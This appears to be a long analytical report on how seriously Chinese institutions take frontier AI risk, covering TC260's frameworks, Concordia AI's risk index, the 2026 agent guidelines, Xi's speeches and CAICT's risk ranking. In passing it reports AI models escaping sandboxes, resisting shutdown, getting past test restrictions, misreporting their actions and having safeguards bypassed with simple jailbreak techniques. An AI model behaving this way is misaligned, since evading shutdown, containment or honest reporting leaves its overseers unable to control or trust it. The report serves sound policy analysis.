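Both Chinese teams have continued this work. The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks and a method for finding and patching vulnerabilities automatically. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, is another framework for evaluating frontier risks. Its team works mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and includes Zeng Yi, who also helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. Repeated testing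 is somewhat better evidence of concern than a single striking paper, because teams must keep spending resources on it after the novelty wears off.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares many more companies, covering 15 leading developers around the world. It tracks cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Its first report was on the third quarter of 2025.

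Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score in these areas. The capability tests measure dangerous knowledge and skills, such as exploiting software flaws. The safety tests measure behavior such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The resulting risk index is highest for models with strong dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a disaster.

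In the first report, the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Concordia AI found a steep rise in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan models and a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok models. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked and then fell in the three other areas. Those for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

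The loss-of-control index is probably the least reliable of the four. It relies partly on tests of honesty. On one of these, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. A model that misreports what it has done is harder to supervise, but a model might also answer truthfully in a test and still disable a shutdown script in the middle of a long task. Questions about chemistry measure dangerous chemical knowledge more directly than honesty tests measure the risk of losing control.

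In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is a more immediate commercial problem, since few customers ask whether a model would resist being switched off. Z.ai's and Moonshot's later precautions against hacking suggest the same. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September 2025, but the finding is not evidence that the principle had made models safer by the following spring. Concordia's platform tracks developers worldwide, so the stagnation may not be specific to China.

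Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A large increase is plausible because models became much better at hacking in 2026. But some of the increase may come from changes to the platform, so it is risky to compare the new figures directly with the 17% to 50% increases of the year before. Concordia AI set the threshold itself, so crossing it did not oblige any developer to act.

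### Who pays, and whether releases have changed

Much of this work comes from publicly supported institutions, including Fudan, a state university, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Local governments in Shanghai and Beijing also set up AI safety laboratories in 2024, according to Concordia AI. State support suggests that officials tolerate unflattering results about major Chinese companies, at least when the results also cover American models, but it doesn't mean that officials asked for these tests.

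*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes Concordia AI as an independent social enterprise. Five of the document's eight contributors are from Concordia AI and the other three are from Z.ai, a model developer. Working with a developer can give an evaluator influence over its practices, but also a reason to grade its models leniently.

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 comes closest to a case of testing changing a release. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. But Z.ai did not attribute the delay to an outside evaluation. The extra work on safeguards also seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a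 study by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) usually got past the safeguards with simple techniques.

Foreign evaluators have had little more success in changing Chinese releases. In August 2026 a British evaluator reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the restrictions placed on it during testing. Moonshot had planned to release the model's weights by late July, before the report came out.

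The Chinese studies tested models that were already available, so they could hardly have delayed their release. A test can affect a release only if the evaluator has access beforehand and someone has the power to block it. China already has a process that meets both conditions. Under rules from 2023, developers must register public chatbots and image generators, and Concordia AI reports that regulators get access to a model before launch and must approve it at both provincial and national level. In 2024, 238 systems went through this process. The tests cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. If the CAC added tests for deception, self-replication or help with weapons, and refused to register models that failed, that would be much stronger evidence of official concern than the voluntary studies.

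## Have the warnings led to binding rules or reached China's leaders?

By December 2026, Xi Jinping had spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, and the Communist Party's theory journal had warned of a threat to human survival. But regulators had not turned these warnings into a clear legal duty for developers. They came closest in May 2026, with government guidelines on AI agents.

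| Step | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | What does it ask for on loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standards system, January 2025 | No | People who write standards | Future standards on the subject |
| Risk-grading standard, begun September 2025 | Not as a draft | Companies and sector regulators | A way to grade AI systems |
| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | No | Providers of AI services | Nothing |
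| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force January 2026 | Yes | The state | Nothing specific |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | As government policy, ranking below a regulation | Developers of agents | The ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| General AI law | Not yet passed | | |

### Standards on loss of control are mostly still plans

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System, which sets out 24 current and future standards for putting Framework 1.0 into practice. Concordia AI found that the committee planned new standards on subjects including loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and agent safety. TC260 proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to deal with loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing it.

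The draft binds nobody, and a finished guide might be only a recommended standard.

TC260 finished its standards on more familiar problems first. Some of its standards on labelling AI-made content were in effect within nine months of the draft, according to Sheehan and Singer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. This order probably reflects the regulators' priorities, but it also reflects how hard the standards are to write. An inspector can easily check whether a video carries a label, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would resist being switched off. TC260 would therefore have struggled to write a good standard on this in 2025, even if it had considered the matter urgent.

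The industry ministry set up its own technical committee on AI standards in December 2024. In March 2025, the committee published a draft plan that covers interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), risk classification and the safety of agents. It aimed to finish the standards in two to three years, so they are not yet overdue.

TC260 has since created a working group for AI safety standards. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in Shanghai in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards. That is a lot of effort, but companies also attend such meetings to influence rules they may later have to follow.

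The committee has also published a 90-page research report on agents. It identifies 11 threats, most of them operational problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, two of the proposed measures reflect some concern about loss of control: limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms that let people intervene.

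### Grading risks and handling emergencies

TC260 began drafting its risk-grading standard ten days after Framework 2.0 came out. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance like this into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States would. The grades would matter for loss of control only if a regulator attached requirements to them, such as making developers get approval before running a model in the top grade.

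The emergency response guide, which TC260 issued on 22 September 2025, is more practical. It tells AI service providers to form response teams, run drills, monitor their systems and contain incidents, for instance by suspending a service or retraining a model. It also tells them to report significant incidents to regulators. The guide sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Like the Framework, it is a technical document without legal force of its own.

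The guide barely covers frontier risk. It addresses three kinds of incident: harmful content, data breaches, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control.

If a model under test in a company's laboratory copied itself to a rented server and no customer lost money or data, the incident would not fit any of the three categories well. It would also score low on all three measures of severity because it had not yet caused harm. Regulators would probably still want to hear about it before the copy did any damage. The reporting channels could still be useful if TC260 later added such incidents.

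In February 2025, the central government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan with one that includes AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. The new plan doesn't specify which AI risks officials should watch for.

### A law that directs the state

China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving AI ethics rules, strengthening risk monitoring and oversight, and promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity.

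This is the only step with the full force of law, but it does very little about loss of control. The article is in a chapter on state support for cybersecurity. Concordia AI points out that it creates no new obligations for developers and does not directly address specific AI risks. 未来网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), a state media commentary, praises it mainly for giving the national AI development strategy a legal form. The clause on monitoring might still help a regulator justify stricter rules later.

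### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) issued guidelines on AI agents. Their formal title, as given in *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026) from the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), translates roughly as "Implementing Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents". Ministries use "opinions" to set policy, and these documents rank below regulations.

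The Straits Times reports that under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also call for safety norms for every stage from development to maintenance.

This is the best example of the Framework's ideas moving into government policy. Framework 2.0 recommended that humans keep final decision-making authority, and eight months later three powerful agencies asked for much the same thing. Companies have good reason to comply even without a threat of penalties, because the CAC also decides whether they may launch their chatbots.

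However, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably has the broad meaning of *shikong*, which would include an office agent that keeps ordering supplies after it should have stopped. A developer could meet the request with ordinary logs, permissions and a stop button, which might not contain a model that was trying to get around them.

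Chinese standards also make it optional for developers to commission safety assessments from third parties. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

### An AI law is still at the research stage

In March 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. This suggests more urgency, but the government still described the work as research. Legal experts have written several draft laws, but these have no official status.

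China's existing AI rules focus on companies that provide AI services to users, and exempt scientific research and the open-source release of models, as Chinese legal scholars and industry experts explained in a 2025 article in *Science*. A new law could close this gap, which is important because loss of control could begin during research, before there is any service to regulate.

The experts presented the exemptions as good for innovation, but they also suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. The group included the lead drafters of two earlier model laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. These employees had little to gain from recommending more caution about their own companies' products, so this is better evidence of concern than another official text would be. However, the experts were specifically worried that people would misuse open models.

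The government has moved faster on misuse too. It has proposed export restrictions on AI hacking tools but nothing comparable for models that resist shutdown.

### The association that was not a regulator

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision system" in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that set the direction of reform for the following years. TC260's warning cannot have prompted the call, because Framework 1.0 came out two months later. The decision linked AI *anquan* with national security, so party leaders may have been thinking about political content and cyberattacks as much as about models escaping human control.

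According to AI Frontiers, many observers expected the call to lead to a Chinese AI safety institute that would test frontier models. In February 2025 a group of institutions launched CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its founding members were:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
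- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two government think tanks, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

The association's leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has been its main public spokesperson; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is more specific than anything in Framework 1.0.

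But in October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Its official address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. It was mainly a way for Chinese experts to talk to foreign ones, and was not set up to do much research or testing itself. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, but endorsing a network of existing institutions takes little commitment.

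The network's lack of a budget does not prove indifference. Canada and France also built their institutes as networks, and members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory pay for their own model tests. But the network is voluntary, so no company has to show it a model or act on its advice.

The association does not seem to have become a supervisor since then, and other bodies have taken on much of the work it might have done. TC260's working group drafts the safety standards, and in diplomacy the government has backed the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to DW. Two of the association's leaders, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, spoke about frontier safety in Shanghai that month, but at a forum run by Concordia AI rather than the association.

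### What Ding Xuexiang and Xi Jinping said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Ding is executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership. He said China would not engage in "reckless international competition", and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence.

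Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they earlier used the term about finance, the government also took concrete action. But Ding was talking about competition between countries, and did not say that AI might escape human control. China was behind the United States in AI at the time and was objecting to American export controls, so a call for less competition would have suited China whether or not its leaders worried about the technology.

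Xi first addressed the subject at home, at a Politburo study session in February 2025, where he placed AI safety within public security, together with disaster prevention and the safety of food and medicines. At another study session, in January 2026, he raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. These sessions are mainly for party officials, so he is less likely to have made these remarks for diplomatic reasons.

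Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that contains his first known use of *shikong* ("loss of control") specifically about AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*. Xi called for legal, monitoring and emergency measures to "ensure AI is always under human control", and TC260 later copied these measures into Framework 3.0.

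Xi also distinguished between inherent and derivative risks, as TC260 had in Framework 2.0. Xi's speechwriters had probably picked up the experts' vocabulary, and the experts had in turn received Xi's instructions. So the speech and Framework 3.0 can't be counted as two independent signs of concern.

Xi also used the speech to encourage more countries to accept China's lead, a day after countries signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization. Renmin University of China (2026) reports that his first point was openness, including open-source AI, and that he paired the demand for human control with a call to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security. China often makes that complaint about American export controls. Xi did not propose any limit on open-source release, although releasing models openly makes human control harder.

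Xi's statements matter more than TC260's because ministries treat what Xi says as instructions. An official who wants to fund testing for loss of control can now cite him.

Xi had another chance to take up the subject in November 2026, when Donald Trump came to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump afterwards announced an agreement with Xi on "joint guardrails" for AI. Trump's treasury secretary added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is hard to know what Xi agreed to.

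### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before that meeting, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models "already show signs of breaking away from human constraints". Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might even arise.

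This goes further than the Framework in one important way, because Qing directly describes the worry that an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Arcesati had doubted in July that Chinese leaders shared this international worry about alignment. The phrase for "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发) is less clear, because some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

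The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of concern than a speech to foreign guests, because the journal's readers are largely party officials and its editors could have criticised the United States or promoted Chinese diplomacy without mentioning human extinction. But Qing Yuan is not a named leader, and the essay may give the journal's view without announcing a new policy.

The warning is also one sentence in a long essay. It ends a paragraph on risks that cross borders, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the essay's whole section on governance challenges, with the warning unchanged. That section also covers inequality between countries and differences in values, so the editors were not singling out the threat to survival.

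Qing's remedies are much milder than the essay's warning. Qing repeats Xi's list of measures and calls for safety red lines without saying where they should be. Qing also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not call for slowing AI development.

Qing recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This is a common way to build trust between rivals, but it would leave loss of control until later. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion might be only a few years away would probably want to discuss loss of control sooner.

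In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), which said that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the incident on the American preference for letting the market lead. Zhong argued that China should speed up governance while continuing to develop and use AI, and that refusing to develop it was certainly not the answer.

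### Two lists of dangers in September 2026

Officials from two parts of the Chinese state listed AI dangers within two weeks of each other. Wang Lihong, a senior cybersecurity official at the CAC, presented her list at a press conference on 1 September, as 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports. State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry handles intelligence and counter-espionage, published his in the government magazine *China Cyberspace* on 13 September. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) summarises Chen's list.

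| | Wang Lihong, CAC | Chen Yixin, State Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreliable and opaque algorithms | Threats to political security |
| 2 | Leaps in ability, with "extreme" loss of control | More powerful cyberattacks |
| 3 | Agents with extensive permissions | Espionage and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse, including in biology, and falling demand for labour | Foreign monopolies on technology |
| 5 | "Technological hegemony" | Strain on laws and social governance |
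| 6 | | AI in warfare |

Wang cited recent sandbox escapes by technology giants' models and said the risk of extreme loss of control required "high vigilance". Chen's six dangers do not include AI escaping human control.

Chen's second danger comes from American models. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and attacks become fully automatic, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. This concern is about who uses the models, not about models acting against their users' wishes.

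Chen's omission of loss of control shows that not every senior official was repeating the Framework's warning, even two months after Xi's speech. Chen may still take the risk seriously, since a security minister would naturally concentrate on foreign threats. The CAC, which guides the Framework, has more reason than any other agency to repeat its warning.

The two concerns can also lead to opposite policies. China has a reason to build a powerful model quickly if the main danger is that Americans will use an equally powerful one against it, but doing so makes things worse if the main danger is that nobody can control such a model. Chen's essay leans towards the first concern. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement".

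## What have China analysts concluded from these texts?

Most specialists on Chinese AI policy accept that concern about frontier risk has grown in China since 2024, and that the government still gives AI development higher priority. They disagree about whether TC260 writes the Framework mainly for foreigners and whether Chinese experts on frontier risk have much influence on policy. It is also unclear how likely Chinese institutions think loss of control is.

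### Growing concern, from a low base

The early evidence was mostly about scientists. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* found that Chinese research on frontier safety had become substantially better and more relevant. It counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, many from just 11 research groups. The papers' topics included "unlearning" (making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge) and tests for power-seeking.

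In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published on 27 August 2024, Sheehan (2024) similarly argued that safety had risen on the Chinese government's list of priorities, but that its concerns were still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. TC260 released Framework 1.0 thirteen days later, so the framework's warning about self-replication cannot have prompted this judgement. Concordia AI noticed the warning, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #17*, headlined the release as a framework "including frontier risks".

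In 2025 analysts began to distinguish growth in concern from how high it was. The AI Frontiers commentary on CnAISDA, the Chinese safety association, draws largely on an earlier paper by the same authors, apparently the June 2025 study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest. They found the testing at member institutions promising, especially at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had adopted the British AI safety institute's evaluation software. But they warned readers not to take this relative progress as evidence of "a high absolute level of concern or action". They thought Chinese work on AI safety remained far less mature than American work, both technically and in policy.

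China's AI safety research has improved over the years, and safety has risen on the government's list of priorities. The research is still much less mature than American work, but that gap is a better measure of capacity than of concern. American researchers started earlier and had the most capable models to study, so China could be behind even if its officials were just as worried.

Sheehan and Singer reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, writing that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both practice and rhetoric. However, they thought the technical detail in Framework 2.0 might mean that Beijing was starting to give substance to "predominantly symbolic rhetoric". They also pointed to a motive for concern that foreign readers may overlook, which is that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. A party official could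 therefore worry about losing control of AI without sharing Western ideas about human extinction.

The agreement among these analysts is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not fully independent. Sheehan and Singer are colleagues at Carnegie, and Singer also co-wrote the June 2025 paper. Concordia AI works on AI safety in Beijing and has some interest in showing that China takes the subject seriously, so its unflattering findings are more persuasive than its encouraging ones. One unflattering finding is that the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law was primarily a "policy signal".

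China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical. It responds to Singer's claim of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading Chinese and American developers. It supports dialogue about catastrophic risks, but argues that the party's political goals severely constrain individual companies and scientists. It adds that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

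This dispute is partly about the word *anquan*, which covers political content as well as frontier risk. A foreign reader who counts every *anquan* measure as a precaution against frontier risk will greatly overestimate Chinese concern about it. China Media Project's argument is a reason to doubt that Chinese scientists' concern about loss of control will determine what the state does, but it does not show that the scientists are insincere.

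### Does TC260 write for foreigners or for Chinese officials?

Sheehan and Singer consider the Framework's audience a key question. If TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, the Framework is part of China's diplomacy, and the warnings may be meant to make China look responsible. If it writes mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, the warnings are much more likely to reflect what the drafters think and to lead to standards and regulations.

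China analysts who studied Framework 2.0 found evidence for both. TC260 published an official English translation of each version, and said Framework 1.0 was meant to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and to help governments agree and work together on AI safety. A few passages called for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats.

On the other hand, TC260 released Framework 2.0 during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, "a thoroughly domestic event", although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. China instead used the UN meetings to launch the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing. Framework 1.0 had also already led to domestic standards.

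Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 "appears to be primarily domestically focused". They see it as a plan that the Chinese bureaucracy can use to write standards and other rules. It also offers other countries a Chinese example to follow, but does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

Framework 3.0, which came out eleven months later, mostly supports this conclusion. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the same annual cybersecurity week, held in Jinan, a provincial capital, according to China Daily. The annual event explains the date well enough without treating the release as preparation for Xi's summit in Washington later that month. TC260 had also published the first two versions during cybersecurity week, on 9 September 2024 and 15 September 2025.

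TC260 also dropped mention of the Global AI Governance Initiative from the preface to the third version. Xinhua's notice of the release mentions the initiative only as the reason for the first two versions. It says TC260 wrote the third to respond to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it.

The translations are weaker evidence. TC260 published Framework 3.0 as a single 130-page file, with the last 82 pages in English. It clearly wanted foreigners to read the text, but translating a finished document takes little effort and doesn't show who the drafters wrote the original for. The official English version from 2024 gives the diplomatic reading some support, because it put the danger of AI seizing control more strongly than the Chinese did, although this could simply have been loose translation.

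Geopolitechs instead describes the change between the first two versions as a move "from a domestic focus to an international presence", noting that Framework 2.0 proposes to advance global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. But the newsletter expects the CAC to keep to its domestic system while the World AI Cooperation Organization represents China abroad. If that happens, Chinese diplomats will need the Framework less, and Sheehan and Singer's reading will become more accurate.

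Their evidence from standards is the weakest part of their argument. The finished standards they cite cover the labelling of AI-made content, which shows that Chinese officials use the Framework, but not that they use its passages on AI escaping human control. TC260's guide to "guardrails" against loss of control was still only a plan. The drafters could have been serious about labelling and added self-replication to the Framework because foreign experts were discussing it.

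The CAC also has an interest in keeping its influence at home, so even warnings written for a domestic audience may not be sincere. The choice of audience is therefore only weak evidence that they are.

### Two commentators who stressed human survival

Two Chinese experts emphasized human survival more in their commentaries on Framework 2.0 than TC260 did in the text itself. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Jiang, Wang saw protecting humanity's long-term survival as one of the framework's ultimate aims, along with national security and social stability.

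Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor who linked the new principle on loss of control to human survival, considered extreme risks one of the framework's most important updates. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, Hong wrote that it had "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations. Hong's two examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour.

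Commentary on a regulator's website is not independent evidence that the regulator's document is good. The CAC chooses what appears there and is unlikely to publish an expert who dismissed the self-replication scenario. Wang also works for a state-backed laboratory that tests models for these dangers and stands to gain if officials consider the subject important.

The commentators' choice of emphasis is informative. Wang chose to stress the survival of humanity, although Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and a commentary could have focused on deepfakes and data leaks. The CAC published Wang's commentary, so the regulator was at least comfortable with Chinese readers seeing its framework this way. Sheehan and Singer treat these explainers as useful guides to how influential scholars read the text, but as imperfect guides to how officials will apply it.

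Hong also presented the framework as good diplomacy, telling China Daily's foreign readers that the measures on labelling and detecting deepfakes showed "China's openness and willingness to cooperate" and offered a "China solution" to global governance. This is compatible with worrying about human survival, but it means the commentary had more than one purpose.

Foreign reports can make this evidence look stronger than it is. In September 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the Chinese authorities regard AI escaping human control "as serious enough to plan for". The report relied partly on an unnamed expert's commentary on the CAC's website, which said the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. This is almost exactly how Jiang reports Hong's view. A reader might count Reuters, China Daily and a Carnegie article as three confirmations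 of the idea, when all three may go back to the same commentary.

### CAICT's "medium-low priority"

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, took a much calmer view. Its 58-page report on AI safety, published on 24 November 2025, ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. *AI Safety in China #24*, also from Concordia AI, summarises the ranking.

| Priority | What puts a risk there | Example |
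|---|---|---|
| High | Serious consequences, high likelihood, already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Technology still at the proof-of-concept stage, or a threat of limited scope | Some uses of AI in emerging fields |

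CAICT does not dismiss the danger that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. It wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

This ranking is better evidence of what a Chinese state institution thinks than most of the warnings are, because an academy that wanted to appear worried about frontier risk would not have ranked loss of control below chatbots leaking data. CAICT's analysts probably considered loss of control possible and very serious but didn't expect it soon.

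CAICT's method is open to criticism because a very severe risk can deserve high priority even if it is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak has a 90% chance of happening and would do one unit of harm, while loss of control has a 0.1% chance and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 10 from loss of control, so loss of control should come first. CAICT could reply that defences against systems that don't exist yet are hard to build, so money spent on current problems does more good. But safeguards take time to develop, and CAICT may not have enough time if it waits until the technology is mature.

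The ranking may also be out of date. CAICT published it eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September 2026 TC260 listed resisting shutdown and escaping test environments as things models had already done. It would now be harder to describe any loss of control as unlikely in the near term, though CAICT could still argue that these incidents were far from a permanent loss of control over an AGI.

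The rest of the report suggests that CAICT was more worried about misuse. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

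Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed these dangers. His public remarks are apparently a poor guide to what CAICT's staff work on. CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. This observation, from a Chinese state institution, supports China Media Project's point about the different meanings of safety.

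Reuters' phrase "serious enough to plan for" is compatible with CAICT's ranking, since governments plan for many disasters they consider unlikely. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, wrote in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". An official with that view would support monitoring and emergency plans but see little reason to stop building more capable models.

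### How much influence do the experts have?

Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academics and well-known commentators were arguing intensely about AI governance, but that the government had become much more cautious and many of these discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking".

Concordia AI saw something similar that November at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In a report led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, around 40 Chinese and foreign experts warned that advanced AI posed risks "even" to human survival. They proposed international emergency procedures, which could include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Concordia AI concluded that discussion of frontier risk there still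 came mainly from experts rather than top leaders, although it thought the report might influence the CAC.

Some Chinese scholars want far stronger measures than TC260 has proposed. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led work on one of the model AI laws, argued in late 2025 that future superintelligent systems could threaten human existence. Zhou wants the State Council to have legal authority, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. But Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars did not even agree on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

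Sheehan and Singer are more optimistic about the experts' role. They say the Framework shows how the party-state tries to understand a new technology before deciding what to do. On this view, experts may seem to have little influence for several years because officials are still learning. The rules on recommendation algorithms took about three years to go from the first committee work to a binding regulation, so the lack of binding rules on loss of control by September 2025 was not strong evidence that the experts had failed.

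The events of 2026 give both sides some support. In July, Xi used the experts' distinction between inherent and derivative risks, so at least some of their ideas had reached the top leadership. However, no law yet gives the State Council the power that Zhou described, and the experts have influenced leaders' statements more than the legal requirements on developers.

### How the assessments changed in 2026

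By May 2026, AI safety was again a subject for talks between China and the United States. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion with Sheehan and the former White House official Julian Gewirtz, opened by noting that Anthropic's new model Mythos had upset everyone's expectations of what AI could do. This makes it harder to claim that Chinese concern about frontier risk grew in 2026, because Chinese officials had a new reason to fear what Americans might do with such a model, whether or not they feared losing control of their own models.

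Concordia AI released its annual *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July 2026, three days before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference. The report therefore does not assess the speech, which was Xi's clearest statement on loss of control up to then. Concordia AI covered the speech in a special edition two weeks later.

The source of the warnings changed between two headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter. The first, in September 2024, reported that a "standards body" had included frontier risks, and the second, in September 2026, that "China's AI regulator" had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology. Together with Xi's speech, this is a real change from the World Internet Conference of the previous November, when Concordia AI found top leaders largely silent.

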